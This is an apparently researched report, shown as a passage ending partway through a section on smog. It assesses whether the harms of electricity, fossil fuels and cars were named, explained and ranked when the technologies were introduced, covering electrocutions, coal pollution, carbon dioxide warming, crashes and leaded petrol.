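Warming is listed only under fossil fuels, although power stations and cars cause it too. All three do so by releasing carbon dioxide, so a person who understood that burning coal would warm the climate had made the discovery that matters for the other two. Listing warming under all three technologies would add two rows, and a single success or failure of foresight would count for 3 of 15 rows (20% of the score) instead of 1 of 13 (about 8%). The greenhouse effect of CFCs has its own row because someone who knew about carbon dioxide would still have had to find out that CFCs, which are different gases, trap heat.

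Other groupings are more arguable. Lead could have its own row, since oil companies began adding it to petrol decades after the first cars went on sale, and people could have known that lead was dangerous without knowing that exhaust gases were. Much of the loss of privacy now happens on social media, but it is listed under the internet so that it counts only once. The row on adolescents' mental health is provisional, because researchers still dispute how much of the harm social media causes.

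## Electricity: fears of shock and fire, and the harms that followed

This report dates the introduction of electricity to 4 September 1882, when Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station in New York started up, selling current for indoor lamps. The date could also be set a few years earlier, when some companies were already running arc lights, which were glaring lamps with carbon rods. Mass adoption came in the 1920s, when electricity reached half of American homes.

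### The wires over New York

Arc lights often ran at 2,000 volts or more, and their wires hung over the streets of New York, tangled with telegraph, telephone and burglar alarm wires. A telegraph wire normally carried too little voltage to hurt anyone, but if it touched a lighting wire whose insulation had worn away, it could kill somebody several blocks from where the wires touched.

John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, apparently died in this way on 11 October 1889. He was working on a pole, and his body hung burning in the wires as a lunchtime crowd watched from below. Jonnes (2004), in *New York City's First Blackout*, writes that the mayor responded by ordering the high-voltage arc lights off. More than a thousand lamps went dark three days after the accident.

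Some people cut down poles themselves or threw away their telephones, and others were afraid to touch a doorbell or put a key in a lock, according to h2g2's *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks* (2023), an amateur history that quotes the newspapers. Sullivan notes that most New Yorkers still found it impossible to give up electricity.

People feared such accidents before Feeks died. The day before his death, the New York Sun reported that the mayor had doubts about insulation and that Edison shared them. Almost two years earlier, *A Warning from the Edison Electric Light Co.*, a pamphlet from about the end of 1887, had reprinted press reports of electrical deaths in Detroit, Cincinnati and New York.

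Counts of deaths varied widely. According to h2g2, the Evening World found two deaths and 17 injuries in the previous two years. *Deaths from Electricity*, a report by the New York correspondent of the Daily News, claimed to have official records of 116 deaths across the country in nine years, 25 of them in New York City. Harold P. Brown's letter to Thomas Alva Edison of 22 October 1889 lists 42 deaths for 1888 and says that the list probably covered little more than half the total. The Worcester Spy put the number at two or three men a week, or between 100 and 160 a year. These differences don't affect the scores, because all of the sources agreed that the wires were killing people.

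### Edison's interest in the danger

Edison's company sold direct current at low voltage. Its rival, George Westinghouse, sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, and sent it out at high voltage to save copper. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published in November 1889, Edison illustrated the saving with forty arc lamps wired in a row. At 50 volts each, they need 2,000 volts. Splitting them into four circuits of ten would cut the voltage to 500 but require two and a half times as much copper.

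Edison therefore benefited whenever the public feared high voltage, and editors wanted to hear from him. On the day Feeks died, Joseph Clarke, a newspaperman who had watched it happen, wrote to Edison that his views would now be "most opportune". Three days later the editor of the *North American Review* asked him for an article. Edison's letter to the magazine repeats a telegram in which the editor warned that the public would probably have forgotten too much if the article came out any later.

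In the article, Edison cited nearly a hundred deaths, said that he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely, and denied that he was arguing for a monopoly. He called his own current harmless. Yet he described how his company's underground wires had crossed near Wall Street and, at only 110 volts, melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones around it. He considered this an expense for the company but no danger to the public, which is hard to accept from someone warning about fire. Ferranti and Ince, who defended alternating current, wrote a long reply, and James Dredge wrote to Edison to offer him space in the journal *Engineering* to answer it.

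Edison was a competitor, but his warning can still count as naming a harm. For the explanation test, he cited a French scientist's experiments on animals, in which an alternating current killed at just above 120 volts, while a steady current of 420 volts killed only after repeated interruptions. The evidence for ranking, however, has to come from people with different interests.

Fire insurers are the best candidates for impartial judges of the danger, since they lost money when buildings burned and had no stake in which electrical system won. The Edison Electric Light Company pamphlet quotes several of their rules from 1887. The Boston Board of Fire Underwriters required converters, the devices that reduce the voltage for household use, to stay outside buildings. The New England Insurance Exchange wanted wires at least a foot apart and seven feet above flat roofs, and banned concealed wires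 to lamps. In London, the Phoenix Fire Office called for switches in fireproof boxes. Edison's company chose these extracts to embarrass Westinghouse, so a fair selection might have looked milder.

### How the danger came under control

The insurers' rules were early wiring codes, and most kept high voltage away from people and from anything that burns. A foot of space between wires stopped a swinging wire from touching the next one, and putting the converter outdoors kept the street voltage out of the house. Leaving wires in view presumably let an inspector see where the insulation had worn.

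Burying the lines put them out of reach of pedestrians and falling telephone wires. New York had started removing overhead wires in the spring of 1889, before Feeks died. h2g2 reports that the courts sided with the city against the companies that objected.

Edison thought burying the wires would make things worse. He argued that moisture and gas would rot the insulation, and that one bad wire would then electrify all the others in the same conduit, moving the deaths from the street to "man-holes, houses, stores, and offices". He wanted a legal limit on voltage, and compared it to the rules that had made steam boilers safe by limiting their pressure and requiring inspections. According to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*, the president of the city's Board of Health came to hold much the same view.

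The Edison company's pamphlet had also predicted that legislators would soon abolish high voltage. Instead, alternating current, which Edison wanted banned, became the standard, and cities buried the wires. Edison was right about the harm and about the need to inspect insulation, but his forecast of what burying the wires would do was a false alarm, like the fear of front-door keys.

### The smokeless city

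Most early power stations burned coal, and people already knew that coal smoke was harmful. *Selling the Smokeless City*, a history of British advertising about smoke, dates the first campaign groups to the 1840s. But the campaigners saw electricity as a cure. After the First World War, the gas and electricity industries worked with them and advertised their products as clean and modern. As late as 1961, a General Electric Company advertisement showed a candle snuffer being lowered onto a smoking factory chimney.

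The promise was partly true. Smoke from household fires came out at street level, where it did the most damage, and a family that switched to electric heating stopped adding to it. The power station burned coal instead and released the smoke through a tall chimney. Many people wrongly thought the atmosphere could dilute whatever such chimneys released.

One prominent engineer, Charles Proteus Steinmetz, did warn about coal smoke in "The Future of Electricity", a 1910 lecture to students at a trade school in New York. EBSCO's *Steinmetz Warns of Pollution in The Future of Electricity* quotes his prediction that, probably before soft coal ran out, people would recognize "the viciousness of poisoning nature and ourselves with smoke and coal gas". Much of the lecture concerned other things. Steinmetz wanted to spread demand for electricity evenly over the day and year, and he expected that once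 coal was gone, dams would turn every fast river into a chain of slow pools.

His remark passes the naming test because he identifies the source of the harm and who would suffer. It barely qualifies as public, because the printed lecture had a limited circulation. It is debatable whether the remark passes on explanation, since "poisoning" roughly describes what coal fumes do, but he gives no evidence in the quoted sentence.

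The failure to rank pollution among the main risks of electricity is clearer. Many American cities had smoke ordinances by then, and some employed engineers as smoke inspectors, so officials did treat coal smoke as a danger, but they were regulating chimneys in general. According to EBSCO, the First World War undid much of the officials' progress against smoke, because smoke came to stand for war production. In Milwaukee, the number of smoky days rose fourfold between 1916 and 1918.

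The rule about precautions suggests that the old warnings about coal smoke did not cover power stations, though a generous scorer might say they did. The deaths later turned out to come from fine particles that form in the air from sulphur dioxide, an invisible gas. Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023) studied these particles in *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*. Burning coal more thoroughly gets rid of soot but leaves the sulphur dioxide, so a city could have met every demand of the early campaigners for clear chimneys and still had most of this harm.

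To make their estimate, they first modelled how much pollution the wind carried from each of 480 American coal plants to each postal district every year. They then compared those amounts with records of 32.5 million deaths between 1999 and 2016 from Medicare, the public health insurance that covers Americans aged 65 and over. Each extra microgram of coal particles per cubic metre of air was associated with a death rate about 1.25% higher, roughly double the increase earlier research had found for fine particles from all sources. Finally, they calculated how many people would have lived longer if the plants had emitted no sulphur dioxide.

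Henneman and colleagues estimated that coal particles caused 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020, with a 95% confidence interval of 420,000 to 500,000. The real uncertainty is wider. Their estimate was 200,000 to 240,000 when they assumed that coal particles were no more harmful than other particles, and 790,000 when they adjusted their exposure estimates to match measured sulphate. Some unmeasured difference between polluted and clean districts could also explain part of the result. However, death rates fell further in districts where pollution fell further, as one would expect if the particles were the cause.

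By the study's main estimate, coal particles killed an average of more than 43,000 people a year between 1999 and 2007. The Worcester Spy's alarming figure for electric wires comes to fewer than 160. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since far more people used electricity by 1999 and no individual death can be traced to the particles. But the gap is so large that better figures would be unlikely to reverse it. The study also leaves out people under 65, other countries, and most of the twentieth century.

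The harm proved quite easy to reduce once regulators acted. At the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania, estimated deaths fell from 640 a year to 80 after the owners installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Nationally, estimated deaths had fallen to 1,600 a year by 2020.

### When the current stops

Customers complained about power failures almost from the start. Pearl Street stopped for two hours in its first year. A letter from New Orleans in the Edison Electric Light Company pamphlet, dated November 1887, describes a station where a broken engine and burnt-out generators left customers without electric light for a week. That failure could reasonably be called a blackout, and it came before the darkness of October 1889, which Jonnes calls the nation's first.

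These failures were a nuisance more than a disaster, because people still had older forms of lighting. The New Orleans customers went back to gas, candles and kerosene, and gas shares rose. The borough of North Plainfield, New Jersey, planned to buy oil lamps after a quarrel with its lighting company left the streets dark.

In 1889, New York's mayor could switch off the arc lights as a safety measure. A mayor who did the equivalent today would put lives at risk, because hospitals, water pumps and traffic signals all need power and most of the alternatives to electricity have gone. Writing in 2004, Jonnes described the previous year's blackout, then the largest in American history, as a reminder that electricity is "the lifeblood of our civilization".

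The complaints of 1887 were arguably a warning about widespread blackouts. Edison's company already treated reliability as a selling point. Its pamphlet explained that many generators feeding one network of wires could cover for one another, so that a breakdown would not put out a single lamp. That precaution protects against the failure of a machine, but much less against the failure of the whole network, which leaves more people in the dark as the network grows. A generous scorer could credit the New Orleans letter with both naming the harm and explaining it. A strict one would say that the letter described bad service, and that nobody in 1887 depended on electricity enough to suffer the later harm.

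### The scores

The dangers of shock and fire were largely foreseen when electricity was introduced. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which Edison quotes, let the government make rules to protect the public "from personal injury or from fire", so both harms had been named by then. The danger had probably been explained too, because witnesses before a House of Commons committee put the safe limit at 250 to 300 volts, though the company's pamphlet doesn't date the hearing. Whether the harms met the test for ranking in 1882 is arguable, because the test requires two bodies and Parliament is the only one identified for that year. They clearly met it by 1887.

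"None known" in the table is a weaker finding than "no", since one pamphlet or newspaper column from 1882 could overturn it.

| Harm | At introduction, 1882 | At mass adoption, 1920s | Deciding document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock and fire | Named: yes. Explained: probably. Ranked: arguable | Named, explained and ranked: yes | The 1882 Act, quoted by Edison; insurers' rules of 1887, quoted by the Edison Electric Light Company |
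| Power-station pollution | None known on any test | Named: yes. Explained: arguable. Ranked: no | Steinmetz's lecture of 1910, quoted by EBSCO |
| Dependence on supply | None known on any test | Named: arguable. Explained: arguable. Ranked: none known | New Orleans letter of 1887, printed by the Edison Electric Light Company |

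## Fossil fuels: early predictions of warming from carbon dioxide

This section covers all warming from fossil fuels, including the carbon dioxide left out of the electricity scores. Scientists understood the physical effect early. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. But he expected coal burning to take centuries to change the air, and he thought the warming would be beneficial.

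### Foote and Tyndall

In 1856 the American scientist Eunice Foote filled one glass cylinder with carbon dioxide and another with ordinary air, and stood both in the sun. In the results Morrow quotes in *Eunice Foote*, the air reached 106 °F and the carbon dioxide 125 °F, and the carbon dioxide took many times as long to cool. Foote concluded that if the air had once contained more of the gas, as some people supposed, the Earth must have been warmer then.

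An important limit of Foote's experiment was that glass blocks infrared radiation, the form in which the ground loses heat, so she was measuring how gases warm inside a small greenhouse. Ortiz and Jackson (2020), in *Understanding Eunice Foote's 1856 Experiments*, note that she did not investigate what caused the warming. Her work grew out of a dispute among magazine readers about why valleys are warmer than mountain tops.

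John Tyndall, a physicist in London, measured the absorption of infrared directly. In 1861, he suggested that changes in water vapour and carbon dioxide might have produced "all the mutations of climate which the researches of geologists reveal" (quoted in Plass, 1956, *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change*). Like Foote, he was explaining past climates. Neither passage mentions coal, so neither is a warning about fossil fuels.

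### How Arrhenius calculated the warming

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius set out to explain the ice ages in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896). He needed to know how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb infrared, but he couldn't afford the apparatus to measure it. He instead used measurements of the moon's heat by the American astronomer Samuel Langley, who had split it with a prism into 21 groups of rays. Arrhenius reasoned that the moon is about as warm as the Earth and therefore gives off similar radiation. When the moon is low in the sky, its rays cross more air and so more carbon dioxide, while the amount of water vapour in their path also depends on the humidity that night. Arrhenius could therefore separate the effects of the two gases by comparing observations at different moon heights and humidities.

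Arrhenius then assumed that the ground and the air each lose as much heat as they gain. If the air absorbs more of the radiation from the ground, the ground has to warm until its heat gains and losses balance again. He solved this for each ten-degree band of latitude and each season, and calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by about 5 °C near the equator and 6 °C in the far north.

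He also noticed a regularity. Multiplying the carbon dioxide by 1.5 warmed the ground by about 3.4 °C, and multiplying it by 1.5 again added about the same amount. If K is the new quantity of carbon dioxide divided by the old one, the warming is therefore roughly

ΔT ≈ 3.4 °C × ln K / ln 1.5

This gives 5.8 °C for a doubling.

Some of Arrhenius's success was probably luck, because his data were poor. Langley's readings varied so much from one period to another that Arrhenius multiplied some of them by as much as 2.31 to make them comparable. Three of Arrhenius's absorption figures implied that a gas strengthened the rays passing through it, which is impossible, so he set them to zero.

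The 1896 paper contains no forecast of warming from coal. It quotes a colleague, Professor Högbom, who calculated that burning a year's coal, then about 500 million tons, would add roughly a thousandth to the carbon dioxide in the air. At that rate, a doubling would take about a thousand years even if all of it stayed in the air. Högbom thought rock weathering removed about as much carbon dioxide as coal added, and that the industrial source was temporary.

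### A warmer climate as good news

Arrhenius linked warming to coal burning in a popular book, *Worlds in the Making* (1908). By then he estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 4 °C, and he expected industry to change the amount in the air noticeably within a few centuries. Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes his hope that people would enjoy larger harvests and "ages with more equable and better climates", especially in the colder regions.

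NASA Earth Observatory says Arrhenius had become "concerned" about rising emissions by 1904, but the only evidence it cites is his remark about a noticeable change within a few centuries. In his book, the danger he discussed was another ice age, which might drive people out of the temperate countries. He concluded that burning coal made this less likely, which was reasonable for a Swede comparing warming with a return of the glaciers.

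Arrhenius's estimate of how fast carbon dioxide would build up was a bigger problem. He estimated that each year's coal burning added one seven-hundredth to the carbon dioxide in the air, and that the sea absorbed five sixths of this addition. At a constant rate of burning, a doubling would take about 4,200 years. He did say that the gas would build up faster if consumption kept rising, and his own figures show coal use growing from 510 million tons in 1890 to 890 million in 1904, or about 4% a year. If that growth had continued, the doubling would have taken only about 130 years.

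According to the Zinn Education Project's *Oct. 15, 1902*, the Selma Morning Times reported in October 1902 that Arrhenius had "a new theory of the extinction of the human race". The newspaper said that burning coal would heat the Earth almost to boiling point within "a few cycles of 10,000 years". It correctly identified carbon dioxide from coal as the cause of warming, but it greatly exaggerated the heat and placed the danger too far in the future to cause concern.

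### Two scientific objections

Most scientists were not persuaded that extra carbon dioxide would have much effect. Around 1900, the physicist Knut Ångström and others concluded from laboratory tests that the gas already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could. Each gas absorbs only certain bands of wavelengths, and once a band is "saturated", adding more gas should make no difference. By 1909 critics had answered that the tests used heat sources at 100 to 300 °C, much hotter than the ground, and that newer measurements showed absorption would rise by about a tenth if carbon dioxide doubled.

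A related objection lasted longer. Water vapour absorbs strongly in the same part of the spectrum, so it seemed to leave no radiation for carbon dioxide to absorb. Plass quotes a climatologist who wrote in 1951 that scientists had abandoned the theory for this reason.

Plass gave two answers. First, water vapour thins out quickly with height while carbon dioxide stays almost evenly mixed, so even a short distance above the ground carbon dioxide controls how much heat gets through in its main band. Second, an absorption band consists of many narrow lines, and the lines of the two gases fall at random relative to each other. The share of radiation that passes both gases is therefore close to the product of the shares that pass each one, so adding carbon dioxide still reduces the amount that escapes. If water vapour lets through 40% and carbon dioxide 50%, about 20% escapes. If more carbon dioxide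 lowers the carbon dioxide figure to 40%, about 16% escapes.

Using an early electronic computer and new laboratory measurements, Plass calculated that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 3.6 °C under clear skies, or 2.5 °C with average cloud. Overlap with water vapour would reduce the warming by at most a fifth. He warned that all his temperatures depended on one uncertain number, the extra heat that the Earth radiates to space for each degree of warming, and would need rescaling when somebody measured it better.

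The other objection was that the sea, which by Plass's figures holds more than fifty times as much carbon dioxide as the air, would absorb the extra gas. Plass replied that the sea mixes very slowly. Radiocarbon dating suggested that deep water near Newfoundland had last been at the surface about 1,700 years earlier, and that a full turnover might take 10,000 years. Most of the sea therefore could not absorb the gas within any period that mattered to people. Sea water's chemistry also limits uptake, since a 10% rise in the carbon dioxide in the air increases the carbon dissolved in the surface water by only about 1%.

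In 1957, Roger Revelle and Hans Suess also studied the exchange of carbon dioxide between air and sea. Their paper's title still treated a recent rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide as a "question". Charles Keeling and his colleagues answered it with regular measurements in Hawaii, which began around that time and showed the concentration rising steadily.

### From slow warming to a public warning

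Before either objection had been settled, the English engineer Guy Callendar claimed that the warming was already under way. SNAC's *G. S. Callendar* describes him as a noted steam engineer and amateur meteorologist who worked from home. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, Callendar (1938) estimated that people had added 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century, and that about three quarters of it had stayed there. He calculated that this was warming the world by 0.003 °C a year. Records from 200 weather stations showed a rise of 0.005 °C a year, so carbon dioxide explained a little over half of the rise by his figures. His summary mentions no harm, and at the rate he calculated, one degree of warming would take more than 300 years.

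Plass expected carbon dioxide to increase by 30% a century, which by his figures means a warming of roughly 1 to 1.4 °C per century. According to Appell (2015), in *Special Message to the Congress on Conservation and Restoration of Natural Beauty*, the Conservation Foundation, an American environmental group, warned in 1963 that carbon dioxide might double in the next century and raise the temperature by 4 °C. Callendar's estimate for a doubling had been 2 °C. Between 1938 and 1963, the expected effect of a doubling grew twofold, while the expected warming per century grew more than tenfold. Most of the change came from mainly economic assumptions about how much fuel the world would burn.

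In February 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told Congress that his generation had altered the atmosphere through "a steady increase in carbon dioxide from the burning of fossil fuels". Lavelle (2015) calls this the first presidential mention of the risk. Appell wrongly attributes the remark to a report by the president's scientific advisers, which did not come out until November. DeSmog (2024) found a July 1965 memo that describes the group studying carbon dioxide as newly set up.

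That report, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965) by the President's Science Advisory Committee, included a 22-page appendix on carbon dioxide from a panel led by Revelle. According to Weather Underground, the possible effects it described included melting of the Antarctic ice cap and warmer seas. The prediction now included a mechanism and consequences that a reader could recognise as damage.

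In 1979, after the White House asked for a second opinion, about ten scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met for the National Academy of Sciences. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause about 3 °C of warming, and probably between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. Callendar's 2 °C, both of Plass's figures and the 4 °C in Arrhenius's book all fall within that range. Only Arrhenius's original calculation is too high, but not by much.

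### What Exxon's scientists projected

Oil companies were doing similar work in private. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares every available projection of global warming recorded by scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed and with forecasts by university and government scientists. Many of the projections came from the company's own models. Most matched the later warming, and they were at least as accurate as the independent forecasts. The company's scientists also rightly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable.

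The study is strong evidence about what the company knew. The researchers say the company's public statements contradicted its own data and exaggerated the uncertainty. The study is weaker evidence about foresight in general, because the projections begin twelve years after the report to Johnson, which was public. Forecasting temperature well is also not the same as forecasting damage, although an internal Exxon memo from the late 1970s did mention "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050".

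Other companies may have known earlier. Supran and colleagues report that the main American oil and gas trade association had known of the problem since at least the 1950s, and the coal industry since at least the 1960s. Under the rule about company secrets, this doesn't change the date at which society foresaw the harm, but it is relevant to who failed to act.

### The scores

Fossil fuels have no clear date of introduction, so the table uses several dates. The latest is 1992, when governments agreed on the United Nations climate convention.

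| Cut-off | Named | Explained | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1882 | Only if Huzar's vague remark counts | None known | None known |
| 1908 | Arguable, from the 1902 newspaper notice | Arguable | None known |
| 1950 | Arguable, as in 1908 | Arguable, with Callendar's added evidence | None known |
| 1965 | Yes | Yes | Arguable at most |
| 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for 1908 and 1950 depend on how one scores the Selma newspaper's notice. A generous scorer could pass it because it describes an injury, a victim and a broadly correct cause, and because burning less coal would have prevented both the real harm and the imaginary one. A strict scorer would call its prediction of near-boiling heat a false alarm and count the harm as missed on all three tests until after 1950.

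Warming from carbon dioxide was not treated as a main danger until much later. The 1965 report covered carbon dioxide alongside sewage, farm waste and many other subjects, and its writers can't count as independent judges of the danger because they were the ones raising the alarm. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act* (Oreskes 2023) traces the subject through federal air pollution conferences later in the 1960s, but those discussions don't show that warming was considered a main danger. In 1980 Congress ordered a comprehensive study, though a study still falls short of action.

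The fair cut-off depends on what "fossil fuels" means. Most British homes burned coal well before 1882, so if the threshold is use by half the households in a leading country, the earliest row applies and the harm counts as a miss. Someone thinking mainly of oil and mass motoring would prefer 1950, and could then argue that the harm passes on naming and explanation.

Under the rules, Arrhenius gets no credit for predicting a benefit. If he did, warming would pass both tests in 1908 and 1950 even without the newspaper, but the verdict for 1882 would not change. A list of large expected effects, good or bad, would have included warming, and someone could have revisited the entry as coal use grew.

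## The automobile: early fears and long-run harms

The year of introduction is 1886, when Carl Benz began commercial production of petrol-engined cars. Hardly anyone had seen a car by then, and the United States still had only about 8,000 in 1900. The cut-off for mass adoption is 1929, because American ownership probably passed half of households during the 1920s. Most of the early fears date from around 1900, so the scores also include 1910.

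Melosi, in *The Automobile and the Environment in American History*, claims that the car's longer-term liabilities "often were unforeseen". His examples are a higher number of accidents than on public transport, the cost of supporting cars and their roads, and smog. Documents from the time support his claim about smog, but much less so about accidents.

### Dust, speed and frightened horses

The early complaints came mainly from people outside the cars. According to Flink's *The Car Culture*, farmers objected that city motorists endangered livestock and horse-drawn wagons, and raised dust that damaged crops and settled on houses. Newspaper reports of accidents turned the wider public against speeding. People also disliked the noise and fumes, though Melosi says many people found the fumes no worse than coal smoke or manure.

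Some of these fears were correct but did not matter for long. Frightened horses stopped being a problem once few horses were left, and paved roads eliminated most of the dust. Both fears therefore count as false alarms, even though the farmers were right at the time.

Flink thinks the hostility was limited, and that only horse breeders and livery stable owners were deeply prejudiced against the car. A Long Island society founded in 1902 to enforce the speed law said that it also opposed reckless drivers of fast horses, and that many of its members owned cars. Some of Flink's evidence comes from motoring magazines, which had an interest in finding little opposition, but the laws of the time were also mild. Only four states had special rules for cars in 1902. Most had speed limits by 1906, usually 20 to 25 miles an hour on the open road, which Flink considers the limit of safety on narrow dirt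 roads full of horses. In 1909, most of the states that licensed drivers at all would still send a licence by post.

### A cure for the horse

Many people expected, with good reason, that the car would make cities healthier. American Heritage's *Urban Pollution*, a history of city horses written in the 1970s, reports that a horse produced about 22 pounds of manure a day. Milwaukee, with 350,000 people and 12,500 horses, had to deal with 133 tons a day. New York removed 15,000 dead horses from its streets in 1880. Flies bred in the manure and carried disease. Insurance actuaries found in the late 1890s that people who worked in or lived near stables had more infectious illness than the general public.

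Magazine writers sometimes extrapolated wildly from this evidence. In 1908, Harold Bolce blamed 20,000 deaths a year in New York on diseases carried in dust, mostly from manure, and calculated the savings from replacing every horse with a car or truck. Another magazine described motor vehicles as "always noiseless or nearly so". American Heritage calls the car's advocates extremely shortsighted for assuming that it would create no new health problems.

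That seems fair for 1908, the year Henry Ford launched the petrol-driven Model T, but less fair for the earliest enthusiasts, who often had a different kind of car in mind. *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, a newspaper article of August 1899, promised quiet streets with almost no refuse, but it also predicted that electric cars would replace all other vehicles and that drivers would recharge them at coin-operated plugs in the street. By Melosi's figures, only a quarter of the 4,200 cars built in the United States in 1900 had internal combustion engines, and slightly more were electric. The electric cars needed recharging after 20 miles, and within two decades they had almost disappeared from the market. They would have produced no exhaust in the streets, but presumably there would have been just as many crashes.

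### Crashes

Lawmakers expected collisions from the start. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Pedestrians Ruled the Streets* reports that when Britain's first electric car appeared, the speed limit was four miles an hour, slow enough for a man to run ahead with a warning flag. People needed no science to understand that a heavy machine could injure or kill someone it hit.

As cars became cheaper and faster, fear of them grew into public outcry. In New York's "safety week" of 1922, 10,000 children marched, including a separate group of 1,054 representing the people killed in accidents the year before. Newspapers printed cartoons of the grim reaper at the wheel. In 1923, campaigners in Cincinnati proposed a law to require every car to have a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Car makers gathered enough support to defeat it, the historian Peter Norton said in an interview for Scientific American's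 *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident*.

The industry also worked to shift the blame to pedestrians. It popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult meaning a country bumpkin, and had Boy Scouts hand out cards telling pedestrians to cross only at street corners. The American Automobile Association became the leading supplier of safety lessons to schools, which taught children to stay out of the road. By the early 1930s the dispute was over. The public still knew that cars killed people, but had come to accept that it was up to pedestrians to avoid the danger.

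Using mainly 2019 data, Miner, Smith and colleagues (2024) report in *Car harm* that road crashes kill about 1.3 million people a year worldwide. They also estimate how many people cars have killed since their invention by adding four components.

| Cause of death | Estimated deaths to date (millions) |
|---|---|
| Crashes, 2000–2022 | 28–29 |
| Crashes, 20th century | 26–40 |
| Air pollution from traffic | 6.3–9 |
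| Lead from vehicles | 0.9–5.7 |
| Total | 61–83 |

Miner and colleagues round the total to 60–80 million deaths. Crashes account for more than four fifths of it, and that part of the estimate is the most reliable because researchers can count crash deaths directly but have to model deaths from pollution. The crash figures include motorcycles, buses and lorries, so they overstate the toll of cars alone, but the total leaves out the effects of noise and of sitting in a car instead of walking.

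Melosi could reply, probably correctly, that people around 1900 had no idea the number would be so large. Crashes still count as a foreseen harm, because a risk assessment from 1900 would have listed them, even if it greatly underestimated the damage.

### Lead in petrol

In December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio found that adding tetraethyl lead to fuel made an engine run more quietly and with more power, as The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* describes. The additive prevented "knock", the uneven explosion of fuel in the cylinder, so engines could use higher compression. General Motors and its partners began selling the fuel as "Ethyl" in February 1923 and avoided the word "lead" in their advertising.

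Doctors already knew that lead was an industrial poison before leaded gasoline went on sale. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, found an October 1922 letter from a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, warning the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He thought lead dust would probably stay in the air near the ground on busy streets. An official advised against investigating because it might take a year, and said that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. When the Surgeon General asked the companies about the risk, Thomas Midgley, who had led the research, replied that they had no experimental data but expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

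General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the question. The contract eventually gave the Ethyl Corporation, the company set up to sell the fuel, the right to approve the results before publication.

Five of the 49 workers processing tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died between 26 and 30 October 1924. Another 35 developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Newspapers called the compound "looney gas" and uncovered deaths at other plants. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts the total at 17 or more deaths. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines announced the day after the fifth death that it had found no danger to the public.

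The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation said that better motor fuels were essential to civilisation and called the additive, tetraethyl lead, an "apparent gift of God". His colleagues argued that it would save scarce oil, that every great advance involves some risk, and that the poisoned workers had been careless. Kovarik (2005) writes in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* that executives also falsely claimed that no alternative existed.

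Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale University, worried more about lead exposure on the streets than in the factories. He predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that almost everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead, accepted that a factory might control its dust, but asked how anyone could do so across a whole country.

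Much of the disagreement was about the burden of proof. Henderson wanted the companies to show that the fuel was harmless before selling it widely. Most of the public health experts present thought that a ban required evidence of injury, and the president of their professional association said that city health statistics showed none. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, argued that if the fuel were dangerous, 27 months of sales would already have produced some poisonings. But 27 months without visible cases proved little about a harm that develops slowly, as did the forty years of CFC use without apparent harm.

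The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of scientists. In seven months it studied 252 workers in two Ohio cities, comparing drivers and garage staff who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and with men exposed to lead dust in factories. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body led to chronic disease, and asked Congress to fund further research. Several members thought the study "half baked", according to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, which dates the first independent follow-up to the 1960s. Until then the Ethyl Corporation paid for most of the research.

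The committee had studied adult workers for a short time, but lead turned out to do much of its damage to small children. Melosi describes how it settled on soil, came into houses on people's shoes and reached the hands of crawling infants, and how it interfered with the development of their nervous systems. American cars had released about seven million tons of lead by 1986. Kovarik reports that 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976, as Henderson had feared, and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars only in 2021. Miner and colleagues attribute about 120,000 deaths a year to lead from vehicles, a figure that includes lead from batteries and paint as well as petrol.

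By 1925 people had clearly named and explained the harm from leaded gasoline, and the bans are enough to show that they ranked it as a major concern. It ranked lower after the committee's verdict the following year. Clark's 1922 warning was in a private letter, so strictly speaking nobody had publicly warned of the harm when the fuel went on sale, although anyone who knew that lead was poisonous and that engines emit what people put into them could have done so.

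### Smog

In the 1940s people in Los Angeles complained about a whitish or yellow-brown haze that made their eyes water. From 1947 the authorities stopped industry from burning coal and fuel oil. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell, but the smog kept getting worse. Melosi credits A. J. Haagen-Smit and other scientists at the California Institute of Technology with finding the cause in the 1950s. Nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) from car exhaust react in sunlight to form substances that irritate the eyes and throat.

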